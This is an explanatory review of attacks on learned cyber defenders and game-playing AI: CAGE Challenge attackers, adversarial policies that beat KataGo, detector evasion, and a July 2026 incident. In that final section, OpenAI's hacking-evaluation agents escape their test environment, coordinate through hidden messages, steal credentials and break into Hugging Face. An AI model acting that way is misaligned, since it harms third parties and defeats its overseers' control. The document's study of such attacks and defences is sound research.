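Defenders in CAGE Challenge 2 face two scripted attackers. BLine starts with the network's layout and goes straight for the critical server. Meander has to explore, and takes over each subnet before moving to the next. The contest added up a defender's average scores against each attacker in games of 30, 50 and 100 turns.

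A defender that did nothing scored −3,112, a simple rule that only restored machines scored −824, and the organisers' trained defender scored −95. The winning team, from Cardiff, scored −54.57. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, came second with −57.14, using a large group of trained policies that voted on each action. A defender they trained with error-free observations and knowledge of which attacker it faced scored −54.73. The best entries therefore handled these two attackers about as well as a defender without those uncertainties.

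### Slightly different opponents

A scripted attacker is as much a part of a defender's training environment as the network is. Training rewards anything that works against the script, including guesses about which machine the attacker will take next. The defender rarely meets situations that the script doesn't produce, so it has little chance to learn how to handle them.

Wolk and colleagues tested this with RandomMeander, a version of Meander that may attack machines it has already exploited. These repeat attacks waste turns, and the simple restoring rule did better against RandomMeander, with its loss falling from 193 to 175. But five of the six trained defenders did worse. The second-placed entry's loss rose from 19.5 to 26.8, and another defender's rose from 22.8 to 37.5. Wolk and colleagues think this is partly because RandomMeander tries to retake machines it has lost, which Meander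 never did during the defenders' training.

These losses are still far smaller than the simple rule's. But RandomMeander chose its targets without regard to the defenders' weaknesses, so it is a weak test of what an adaptive attacker could do.

Small changes to the network had a larger effect. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers, one group of voting policies lost 184 points instead of 59, while the simple rule's score hardly changed. Each machine had a fixed position in the defenders' input, and the defenders had apparently learned which decoys worked on which server. In another test, with four user computers swapped, the defender that had come tenth in the contest did best of the six, losing 95 points compared with 166 for the second-placed entry.

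### Training both sides

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, recommend training attackers and defenders together where feasible, so that the defender faces a wider range of strategies. Their advice comes from a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists, not from an experiment comparing joint training with training against scripted attackers. They still consider scripted attackers useful for finding errors early in development, because a changing opponent would make it harder to tell what went wrong.

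Training both sides makes learning harder because each agent faces an opponent that keeps changing, so what it learned earlier may stop working. The number of possible combinations of states and actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Wolk and colleagues cite earlier work in which Hammar and Stadler trained agents against each other (self-play) but struggled to reach an optimal policy against a changing attacker.

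One remedy is to keep training against old opponents. In policy-space response oracles, each side has a pool of policies. A simulator estimates the payoff of every pairing, and a solver finds the equilibrium, usually a random mixture of policies for each side. Each side then trains a best response to the other's mixture and adds it to its own pool. The process stops when neither new policy improves on the current mixture. In the example above, the defender would keep both waiting and restoring in its pool and learn how often to use each.

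Solving for the equilibrium takes milliseconds, but estimating the payoffs takes much longer. With 20 policies on each side, there are 400 pairings, so simulating 100 games per pairing takes 40,000 games. Adding one policy to each side creates another 41 pairings.

To reduce this computation, Lanier and colleagues simulate only some pairings and predict the rest from earlier results. They prioritise pairings that the equilibrium uses often and whose payoffs are hard to predict. If a payoff estimate is off by 0.4 but the attacker uses the policy in that pairing only 5% of the time, the error changes the defender's expected payoff by 0.02. On two cyber-defence simulators, this method found the least exploitable strategies at the smallest simulation budgets. However, the equilibrium accounts only for policies in the pools, so if training fails to find a strong attacker, the process can stop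 with a defender that such an attacker would beat.

### A stealthier exploit

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained new attackers against two existing CAGE 2 defenders, CardiffUni and KEEP. CardiffUni, which won the contest, has separate policies for BLine and Meander and uses a simple rule to choose between them. KEEP represents the network as a graph so that it can handle different layouts.

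They also gave the attackers two new abilities. One was to flood a machine with traffic, which disrupts its services and may distract the defender, though the attacker can't advance on that machine during the flood. The other was to use an exploit that the defender's monitoring detects only 10% of the time, instead of the usual 95%.

An attacker needs many correct steps to reach the critical server, and the original reward gives it little guidance along the way. Potteiger and colleagues therefore rewarded the attacker first for flooding at least three machines, if it had that ability, then for entering the enterprise subnet, for reaching the critical server and for disrupting it repeatedly. They trained each type of attacker four times and kept the most successful version.

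BLine and Meander never managed to disrupt the critical server. The table shows the share of turns in which the trained attackers did:

| Attacker's abilities | CardiffUni, original reward | CardiffUni, staged reward | KEEP, original reward | KEEP, staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| With stealthy exploit | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
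| With both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

CardiffUni won the contest, in which defenders faced the scripted attackers BLine and Meander, but an attacker using the same actions in a different order disrupted the critical server in two-thirds of all turns. KEEP withstood that attack, although the trained attacker still caused more than twice the losses that either script did.

The choice of reward mattered as much as the new abilities. A tester who used only the original reward would have found that CardiffUni stopped almost everything in the first three rows. Even the staged reward didn't produce the best possible attackers. The attacker with both abilities did worse against each defender than the one with only the stealthy exploit, though having more options should never make an attacker less successful. This may be partly because the staged reward required the attacker to spend time on flooding.

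Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against the new attackers, mixed with BLine and Meander. They left out CardiffUni because its rule for switching policies didn't fit their training method. KEEP's average scores changed as follows:

| Attacker's abilities | Trained attacker, before | Trained attacker, after | BLine, before | BLine, after | Meander, before | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
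| Original | −42.1 | −35.9 | −14.9 | −17.8 | −16.8 | −21.1 |
| With flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −14.9 | −19.1 | −16.8 | −21.5 |
| With stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −14.9 | −24.9 | −16.8 | −21.7 |
| With both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −14.9 | −21.2 | −16.8 | −18.8 |

Retraining reduced the attackers' success to 8% with the stealthy exploit alone and to zero in the other cases. It also made KEEP somewhat worse against the scripts. The decrease, which Potteiger and colleagues call marginal, was at most 10 points, although losses to BLine rose by up to 67%. Retraining is worthwhile if the new attacks are at all likely, because it gives up a few points to avoid losing hundreds.

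However, the retrained KEEP faced only attackers that it had already met in training. Those attackers had learned to beat the old KEEP. Potteiger and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the retrained one, so we don't know how exploitable it is. Retraining fixed the weaknesses that the earlier attackers had found, but it may have created others, as it did in the two-policy example.

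### Thousands of trained attackers

Testing a defender against a newly trained attacker would help, but one attacker's failure would be weak evidence that the defender is robust. The results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on chance and on settings such as the learning rate. If one trained attacker in a hundred finds a serious weakness, a test with 30 independent attackers has a 26% chance of including one that does, and a test with 200 has an 87% chance.

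In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested how much this matters, using simulated robots rather than networks. Their attackers made small changes to what a robot observed. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 trained attackers per robot, while Andam and colleagues used 2,328, from three families of attack with many different settings.

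They compared six ways of making a robot's policy robust. For each, they tried 432 settings from one family of attack and listed the strongest 5%. These lists overlapped very little, so settings that work well against one defence often fail against another. This supports the advice of Tramèr and colleagues to design a new attack for each defence.

The choice of attack could also reverse a ranking. The table compares two of the defences on a walking robot, where higher scores are better:

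| Strongest attack found | PA-ATLA, an earlier defence | Advis, the new defence |
|---|---|---|
| SA-RL family | 4,701 | 2,155 |
| PA-AD family | 3,737 | 3,620 |
| Robust SARSA family | 1,624 | 3,190 |
| Any of the three | 1,624 | 2,155 |

PA-ATLA looks twice as good as Advis against SA-RL attacks alone, but Advis does better across all three attack families. The scores varied so much between runs that even the order is uncertain, though a tester who had used only SA-RL would have missed PA-ATLA's most serious weakness.

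Averages can hide such weaknesses too. In another comparison, the robot with the best average score over 432 attackers failed catastrophically against some of them, while a robot with a lower average did not. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum score, or the average over the few per cent of attackers against which the robot scores lowest. For a network, the minimum is usually more useful, since an intruder can choose the attack.

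Andam and colleagues' own defence, Advis, estimates how a policy would perform under attack without running any attacks during training. It calculates how small changes to the observations could alter the policy's choices, then gives more weight to the games already played that those altered choices would have made more likely. Advis had the best minimum score in all three main tests. But they chose the final version of each defence by testing candidates against the same attackers used for the reported scores, so those scores may be too favourable.

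Evaluating the six defences this thoroughly took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot. Random samples of up to 56 settings never found a stronger attack than the full search, although larger samples came closer. Few researchers could train thousands of attackers on a network simulator, where each game may take much longer. Compared with the full search, four training runs per type of attacker is a small number, so the failures that Potteiger and colleagues found are more informative than the low success rates.

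Luck also affects the defender's training. In CAGE Challenge 4, a later contest with a larger network and a team of defenders, Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times using its published method, slightly repaired. The average scores ranged from −190 to −317. KEEP's small losses against BLine and Meander after retraining could therefore be partly due to chance.

Rice and colleagues also found that 41% of KEEP's loss in that contest came from penalties for restoring machines. The simulator applies this penalty even if the agent is busy and the order has no effect. A low score may therefore reflect how a defender handles the simulator's rules as much as how well it stops intruders. The choice of attacker still had a far larger effect than chance or scoring rules. When Rice and colleagues adjusted the standard attacker by hand to do more damage with the same actions, the losses of KEEP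 and another leading defender rose about sixfold. Part of that increase would probably occur with any defender, because the new attacker spends more of its time on disruption.

### From a simulator to working machines

Defenders can also learn to rely on a simulator's errors. *CybORG++* (2024) provides a debugged version of the CAGE 2 simulator. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent that has learned from such errors may behave unpredictably on a real network.

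Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested defenders in a cyber range, a closed network of virtual machines running real software. The range had 37 machines in four subnets, and simulated employees sent emails, opened files and logged in to other computers. An automated tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time. Defenders could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other subnets.

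Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 of these two-hour episodes. They compared four automated policies:

| Policy | How it responds |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Never acts |
| Fixed rule | Acts against any machine with a sign of attack |
| Vejde | Learned in a simulator with accurate observations |
| Vejde with noise | Learned in the same simulator with 1% false alarms and 1% missed signs |

Five people with experience in log analysis also defended the network. Three faced a "guided" attacker, which took the fastest route to a payroll server. The other two faced an "exploratory" attacker, which chose its targets more randomly and had more actions available.

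At each time step, a compromised machine cost the defender points according to how confidential its data were and how much their integrity mattered. Shutting down a machine cost points for its lost availability, and blocking its traffic cost half as much. These were the average scores with simulated employees present:

| Defender | Guided: damage from attack | Guided: cost of defence | Guided: total | Exploratory: total |
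|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −2,883 | 0 | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Fixed rule | −1,479 | −8,046 | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Vejde | −1,435 | −11,770 | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Vejde with noise | −1,655 | −4,157 | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| People | −2,141 | −815 | −2,956 | −2,875 |

A defender that did nothing had the best average score against the guided attacker, slightly ahead of the human defenders. Against the exploratory attacker, the human defenders lost about a quarter as many points as the defender that did nothing and a third as many as the best trained agent.

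The human defenders won because they rarely disabled machines without good reason. The guided attacker still did more damage against them than against any automated policy that took action.

### The price of a false alarm

Nyberg and colleagues measured false alarms by running the network without an attacker. The chance of a false sign of a given attack step averaged 1.7% per time step, and 3.3% when simulated employees were active. The defenders checked for new events every 30 seconds, so a two-hour episode had about 240 time steps. With employees active, each sign would therefore appear falsely about eight times per episode on average.

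The defender lost 5 points per step for an office computer that was shut down, 2.5 for one that was isolated and 7 for one that was compromised. Even if isolation always prevented a compromise, it would be worthwhile only if the computer had more than a 36% chance of being compromised otherwise. For a shutdown, the threshold is 71%. If most alerts are false, a defender that acts on every one will do more harm than good.

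A single mistake can lose many points because the defenders had no way to switch a machine back on. Shutting down one office computer at the start of an episode lost about 1,200 points, more than the people's average total penalty for defence. The plain Vejde agent's penalty against the guided attacker was equivalent to having nearly ten office computers switched off for the full two hours.

Training with noise made the agent more cautious and cut this loss by almost two-thirds. But the training noise was 1%, less than a third of the real rate with employees present. When employees were active, the agent's total loss against the guided attacker rose from 3,214 to 5,812, mostly because it disabled more machines. Training with a realistic rate of false alarms might have helped, but Nyberg and colleagues didn't try it.

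The scores also depend on how the study weighed security against availability. Attacks by the guided attacker would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the best trained agent to beat doing nothing when employees are present, and about 1.25 times as much when they are not. Against the exploratory attacker, the agent beat doing nothing with the study's weights.

The comparison with people is less precise because each person took part only once, and their total losses ranged from 2,372 to 3,497. They also worked from the monitoring system's own dashboard, while the agents received alerts translated into a short list of possible attack steps. Some of the people's advantage may therefore come from better information rather than better judgement.

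### An attacker that did not learn

The attacker, Lore, chose its actions with a mixture of rules and trained models, but it didn't learn from the defenders or change its strategy between episodes to beat them. Its setting, exploratory or guided, affected the scores more than anything else Nyberg and colleagues varied. The best defender's advantage over doing nothing disappeared when Lore switched from exploratory to guided, even though neither setting was a response to that defender.

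Researchers can also fail to notice that an attacker is weak. For several rounds, a fault kept Lore from working properly, and Nyberg and colleagues at first credited the defenders with stopping it. They found the problem only when they tested a policy that does nothing, which did very well because Lore was not attacking. From then on, they started each day with an undefended round to check that the attacks worked.

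An adaptive attacker who only wanted to disrupt the organisation could trigger alerts on purpose and let the defender shut the network down. The exploratory attacker's scans of the office computers triggered alerts even on machines it couldn't take over, and the defenders sometimes isolated machines in response. In the guided episodes with employees, the plain Vejde agent's own actions already did four times as much damage as the attacker did when nobody intervened.

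## KataGo, a superhuman player beaten by trained opponents

When a trained defender fails in a network simulator, it's hard to say why. It may never have been very good, or the simulator's scoring may have rewarded the wrong behavior. These explanations are much less likely in the board game Go, because its rules are fixed, every game has an exact score, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. These programs also learn by playing to win against an opponent, so one might expect them to withstand a hostile one. Researchers tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

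### A blocker that never stands up

The method comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which tested it on simulated robots. The robots had learned by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The blocker trained by self-play won 47% of games. A new blocker, trained only to beat this runner, won 86%. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

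Gleave and colleagues call such an opponent an adversarial policy. Unlike a feature-level attack, it can't edit the victim's inputs. It can only act in the shared environment and let the victim observe the result. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ never changes, the victim is simply part of that environment:

$$T_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=T\big(s,\,a,\,\pi_v(s)\big)$$

Here $T$ gives the next state of the game from the current state $s$ and both players' actions, and $a$ is the adversary's action. The game is now a single-agent learning problem whose solution is a best response to $\pi_v$. The adversaries trained for less than 3% as many time steps as their victims.

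To find out why the runner fell, the researchers hid the blocker's position from it. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, although it did worse than before against the normal one. So seeing the adversarial blocker made the runner fall. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the falls, because blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games.

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's success rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner, and the new blocker won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner.

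### Training against a frozen KataGo

The robots were clumsy by human standards, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. That explanation doesn't fit KataGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point touching it.

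KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits.

Wang and colleagues froze the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained a much smaller network to beat it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's parameters, so its access fell between white-box and black-box. An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so training started against an early, weak version. Each time the adversary won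 often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to KataGo with more search.

The first successful attack exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. The adversary induced KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on the official score, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues patched this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the patch created a new weakness, because in some positions every available move loses stones and passing is correct.

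The researchers also repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then captures the ring by surrounding it from outside. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring. A human amateur would prevent this by capturing the small group inside first.

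The adversary is otherwise a terrible player and loses to amateurs. This matters for interpreting its wins, because a program that was simply better than KataGo would beat amateurs too. These are its results against unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

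More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but only gradually. Even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary won most games with only 600 visits. With 50 games played, the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, while Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimated it at 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half the training, won 94% of games against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

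### Other programs and human players

The adversary also faced two other superhuman programs it had never played before. It still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, and it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

The automated attack transferred poorly because it relied on details of KataGo that other programs didn't share, but people did much better with the same idea. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt,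 whose code isn't public. An intruder may likewise be able to study one detector, work out its underlying weakness and exploit the same weakness in a different detector.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of making a Go program robust. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun using the first, training on hand-built positions. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with the ring attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. A year later, the original adversary no longer won any games, but a version of it trained further against the updated program won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

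Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attack's success rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attack, starting from an existing adversary. It took only 293 more days of computing to reach a 75% win rate at 4,096 visits.

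The second defence was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the updated KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account from the research institute FAR.AI, compares this to the arms race in cybersecurity. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games against the attacks it had trained on, but the next adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

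Two more adversaries, trained only against the final version, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, so the defence made strong attacks harder to find. The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. With equal search, the original KataGo beat the hardened version in 66% of games.

The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points step by step. That might explain why they misjudge a ring that stretches across the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates the new program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The program was vulnerable too, so convolution can't be the whole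 explanation.

The table compares earlier attacks with newly trained ones. The search budget for earlier attacks varied, but it was 65,536 visits for all the new ones:

| Program | Earlier attack wins | New attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 0% | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 3% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | A few per cent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

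The transformer had never trained against the earlier attack, so its 2.5% doesn't measure a defence in the same way as the other rows. It also had far less training than KataGo.

Even the new attacks may not be the strongest possible. The adversary trained against the May 2024 version also beat the December 2023 version in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more often than the adversary trained specifically against it did. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their own targets, but the final adversary beat all of those targets. By mid-2024, Wu had begun releasing larger and stronger KataGo networks, which Tseng and colleagues didn't test.

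### What self-play leaves out

An agent can have an excellent average record and a terrible worst case because the average depends on how often a weakness comes up. Suppose a program wins a share $w$ of its ordinary games, except that it always loses when a certain type of position arises. If that happens in a share $q$ of games, its overall win rate is

$$(1-q)\,w$$

If only one game in a million reaches a position that exposes the weakness ($q = 10^{-6}$), the win rate falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points, and no ordinary tournament would reveal the problem. An adversary that can steer every game into such a position raises $q$ to nearly 1, and the program loses almost every time.

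KataGo had played about 57 million training games, so if these rings arose in one game in a million, it would have seen only about 57 examples. It may also have learned little from them. In self-play, both players use the same network, so if one misjudges its ring as safe, the other usually makes the same mistake and doesn't attack. Having ruled out convolution, Tseng and colleagues consider this lack of variety among opponents a likely cause of the weakness. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently didn't reach one.

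It is harder to explain why the patches didn't generalise. Nearly all the successful attacks used a ring, and they differed mainly in its size and the shape of the stones inside. A person who knows how to defend against one version can defend against all of them. KataGo trained on many examples but apparently learned something closer to a list of shapes than a general defence. Training against a more varied population of opponents, for instance with policy-space response oracles, might help, but neither Go paper tested this on KataGo.

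### A million games against an opponent that never changes

The attacker in these experiments had advantages that many intruders lack. The original ring adversary played about a million training games and could lose them with no penalty beyond the computing time. Roughly 300 of its 600 visits per move used KataGo's network. If it made 100 moves per game, that comes to about 30 billion evaluations, more probes than anyone could send to a live detector unnoticed. By comparison, Amoeba's agent needed 300,000 decisions to learn to evade a simulated censor.

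But an attacker who can buy or download the detector can run these tests in private. Without a copy, the attacker would have to train on a substitute, and the results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that most attempts would fail. Even so, at a 3.5% success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 30% chance of succeeding at least once.

Changing the victim also makes it harder to attack, though how much harder depends on the changes. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version had trained against 17 successive KataGo releases, and it beat a release it had not trained against. Those releases reflected KataGo's normal training, which included positions from the original attack but none from the new one, and this routine retraining gave little protection. Once Wu added positions from the new attack, that attack soon stopped working, but the protection lasted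 only until the attacker trained again.

The amount of computing each side needs in such a contest favours the defender more than the win rates suggest. Over the nine rounds, the defence used 282 days of computing and the attacks used 5,114, about 18 times as much. However, the defence could train only on attacks that already existed, so Tseng and colleagues had to do the computing for both sides. They conclude that the overall balance still favours attackers, and propose developing ways to generate varied attacks with less computing. A defender who waits for real opponents to supply the attacks avoids the computing needed to generate them, but has to lose to each new attack before learning to stop it.

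Go is also easier to defend than a computer network in one respect, because a perfect player would give up nothing by being robust. A move that refutes the ring attack is also a good move in ordinary play. The hardened KataGo's loss of ordinary strength must therefore come from the limits of its neural network or training. Even a perfectly trained intrusion detector can face a trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, since some disguised attacks look just like benign traffic.

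## A phishing filter and the Hugging Face intrusion in the field

Security teams have had more trouble with learned detectors' everyday mistakes than with attackers who study the detectors. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors and operators used so few. One reason was the harm that errors do. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a missed intrusion can be a disaster and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. These problems add to the base-rate problem that Axelsson had described. Another reason was that the volume of traffic, the length of connections and the mix of applications can all change a lot within hours, which makes it hard to define normal traffic.

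Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an analyst needs to know. An anomaly detector might report that a server sent ten times as much data as usual, but the anomaly score doesn't help the analyst find out whether someone stole a database or moved a backup. They advised researchers to build detectors for narrow, well-understood tasks, so that an alert would mean something specific.

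They worried less about evasion. They judged the risk of a sophisticated evasion attack to be small on many networks, because exploiting the details of a particular model takes skill and time, and most attackers were breaking into whatever they found vulnerable.

Later research with practitioners supports the point about meaning. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres. Many of the alarms they dealt with were technically correct, because the behaviour the tool was meant to detect had occurred, but that behaviour had a legitimate explanation. A more accurate detector would still raise these alarms. To dismiss them, it would need information about what the organisation's own staff were doing.

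### Cropped logos instead of gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real evasion is mostly crude. One of its examples is a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector judged pages by their appearance, and phishers evaded it with simple changes such as cropping or blurring the company's logo. A person hardly notices a blurred logo, and making one requires no knowledge of the model.

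According to elShehaby and Matrawy, Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to evade a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this finding to intrusion detection. It argues that real attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients, and that outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query the detector at all. It concludes that the most practical attacks are blind changes that need neither gradients nor queries, and that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

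These records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. Someone had to recognise the phishing pages as phishing before anyone could study how they worked. If defenders have a 1% chance of noticing each attack that uses gradients, there is a 5% chance that they would notice none out of 300. Even a noticed attack may not reveal how the attacker designed it, because a delay between packets looks the same whether the attacker computed it with gradients or guessed it.

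This makes the absence of gradient attacks weak evidence that they are rare. The evidence that simple methods work is much stronger, since it doesn't depend on whether other attacks went unnoticed. Because simple methods work, attackers also have little reason to try anything harder. A defender should therefore test blind changes first, and some published defences would do badly on that test. AMDS, for example, did much worse against blind shifts of every feature than against gradient attacks.

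But an attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. The paper's gradient attack works in much the same way, except that it uses the gradient to guide the changes. Amoeba's agent and the attack on Kitsune didn't use the target's gradients either. An attacker's ability to try many variations and learn from the results matters more than how the attacker chooses them, and software can try a great many without a break.

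### An intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, able to use software tools and decide what to do next. Some escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported in August that they had compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI hadn't intended this, and attributes it to the agents' attempts to solve their tasks.

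Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The incident is unusually well documented because both the victim and the attackers' owner published accounts. However, both companies have reputations to protect, and Wijk and colleagues did not try to confirm OpenAI's account. The two investigations did independently find the same stolen credentials, which corroborates the accounts on one important point.

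### What the defenders noticed first

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, AI helped to detect the intrusion. The company's anomaly-detection system uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in security data. Correlating several signals exposed the intruders.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the company's later timeline, is less flattering. It reports that several layers of the security system produced signals, but the alerts got too little priority and nobody connected them during the attack.

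Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. According to noze's daily figures, the agents took 11,569 of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions on Saturday and Sunday, and the last one came on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the signal took longer to reach someone in this attack.

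The disclosure gives no false-positive rate for the language model's sorting and no estimate of what it misses. The model caught one intrusion that involved thousands of actions, many of which failed. We can't conclude that it would catch a quieter one, or that analysts without a language model would have missed the same signals.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its monitoring raised an alert twice in the two weeks before the intrusion and again six days after it ended:

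| Date | What triggered the alert | What the responders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A sweep of network ports inside the research environment | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided not to stop the run |
| 5 July | An internal software server that had become unavailable | Found that agents had taken control of the server, took it offline and revoked their credentials |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to systems that manage identities and permissions | Investigated, then stopped the evaluation |

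The detectors flagged the port sweep in June, and the responders identified the right source. But a port sweep is easy to explain away in an environment where agents are supposed to be hacking. The alert resembled the alarms that Alahmadi and colleagues heard about, which are accurate but have a legitimate explanation. Here the explanation was only partly right, because the agents were doing an authorised test but were also using the server to pass messages and move through the network.

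After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests two days later. The people in charge of incident response didn't yet realise how much the agents were communicating or why that mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Lowering the detection threshold wouldn't have helped, because they didn't understand what the alerts meant.

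Even the alert on 19 July didn't point to Hugging Face. OpenAI had read about the intrusion and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew an intruder had them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the account where the files were stored. Comparing the two investigations identified the attacker, which neither company's detectors had done.

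OpenAI also found during its investigation that agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed credentials on 26 May to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, and it published the details three months later. An ordinary criminal group would not have searched its own records and reported what it found, so cases like this are usually missing from the evidence about real attackers.

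### Reading 17,600 actions

Hugging Face then used language models to analyse the log and work out what the agents had done. Reading 17,600 actions at one minute each would take a person about 290 hours. The models put together a timeline, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but it didn't do the same work by hand to check. The full technical timeline appeared on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended.

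This speed also depended on some luck. The agents had used a machine outside Hugging Face as a base, and the security team recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. A defender who never obtains the attacker's logs has only its own records to work from. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed the actions from the recovered logs, matched them with its own records and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The total covers only the actions it could recover.

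Hugging Face's logs were hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company found after decoding the traffic. Encrypted payloads posed the same obstacle for PAYL and Anagram. Hugging Face's defenders could eventually decode the traffic, but only after they knew it was encoded.

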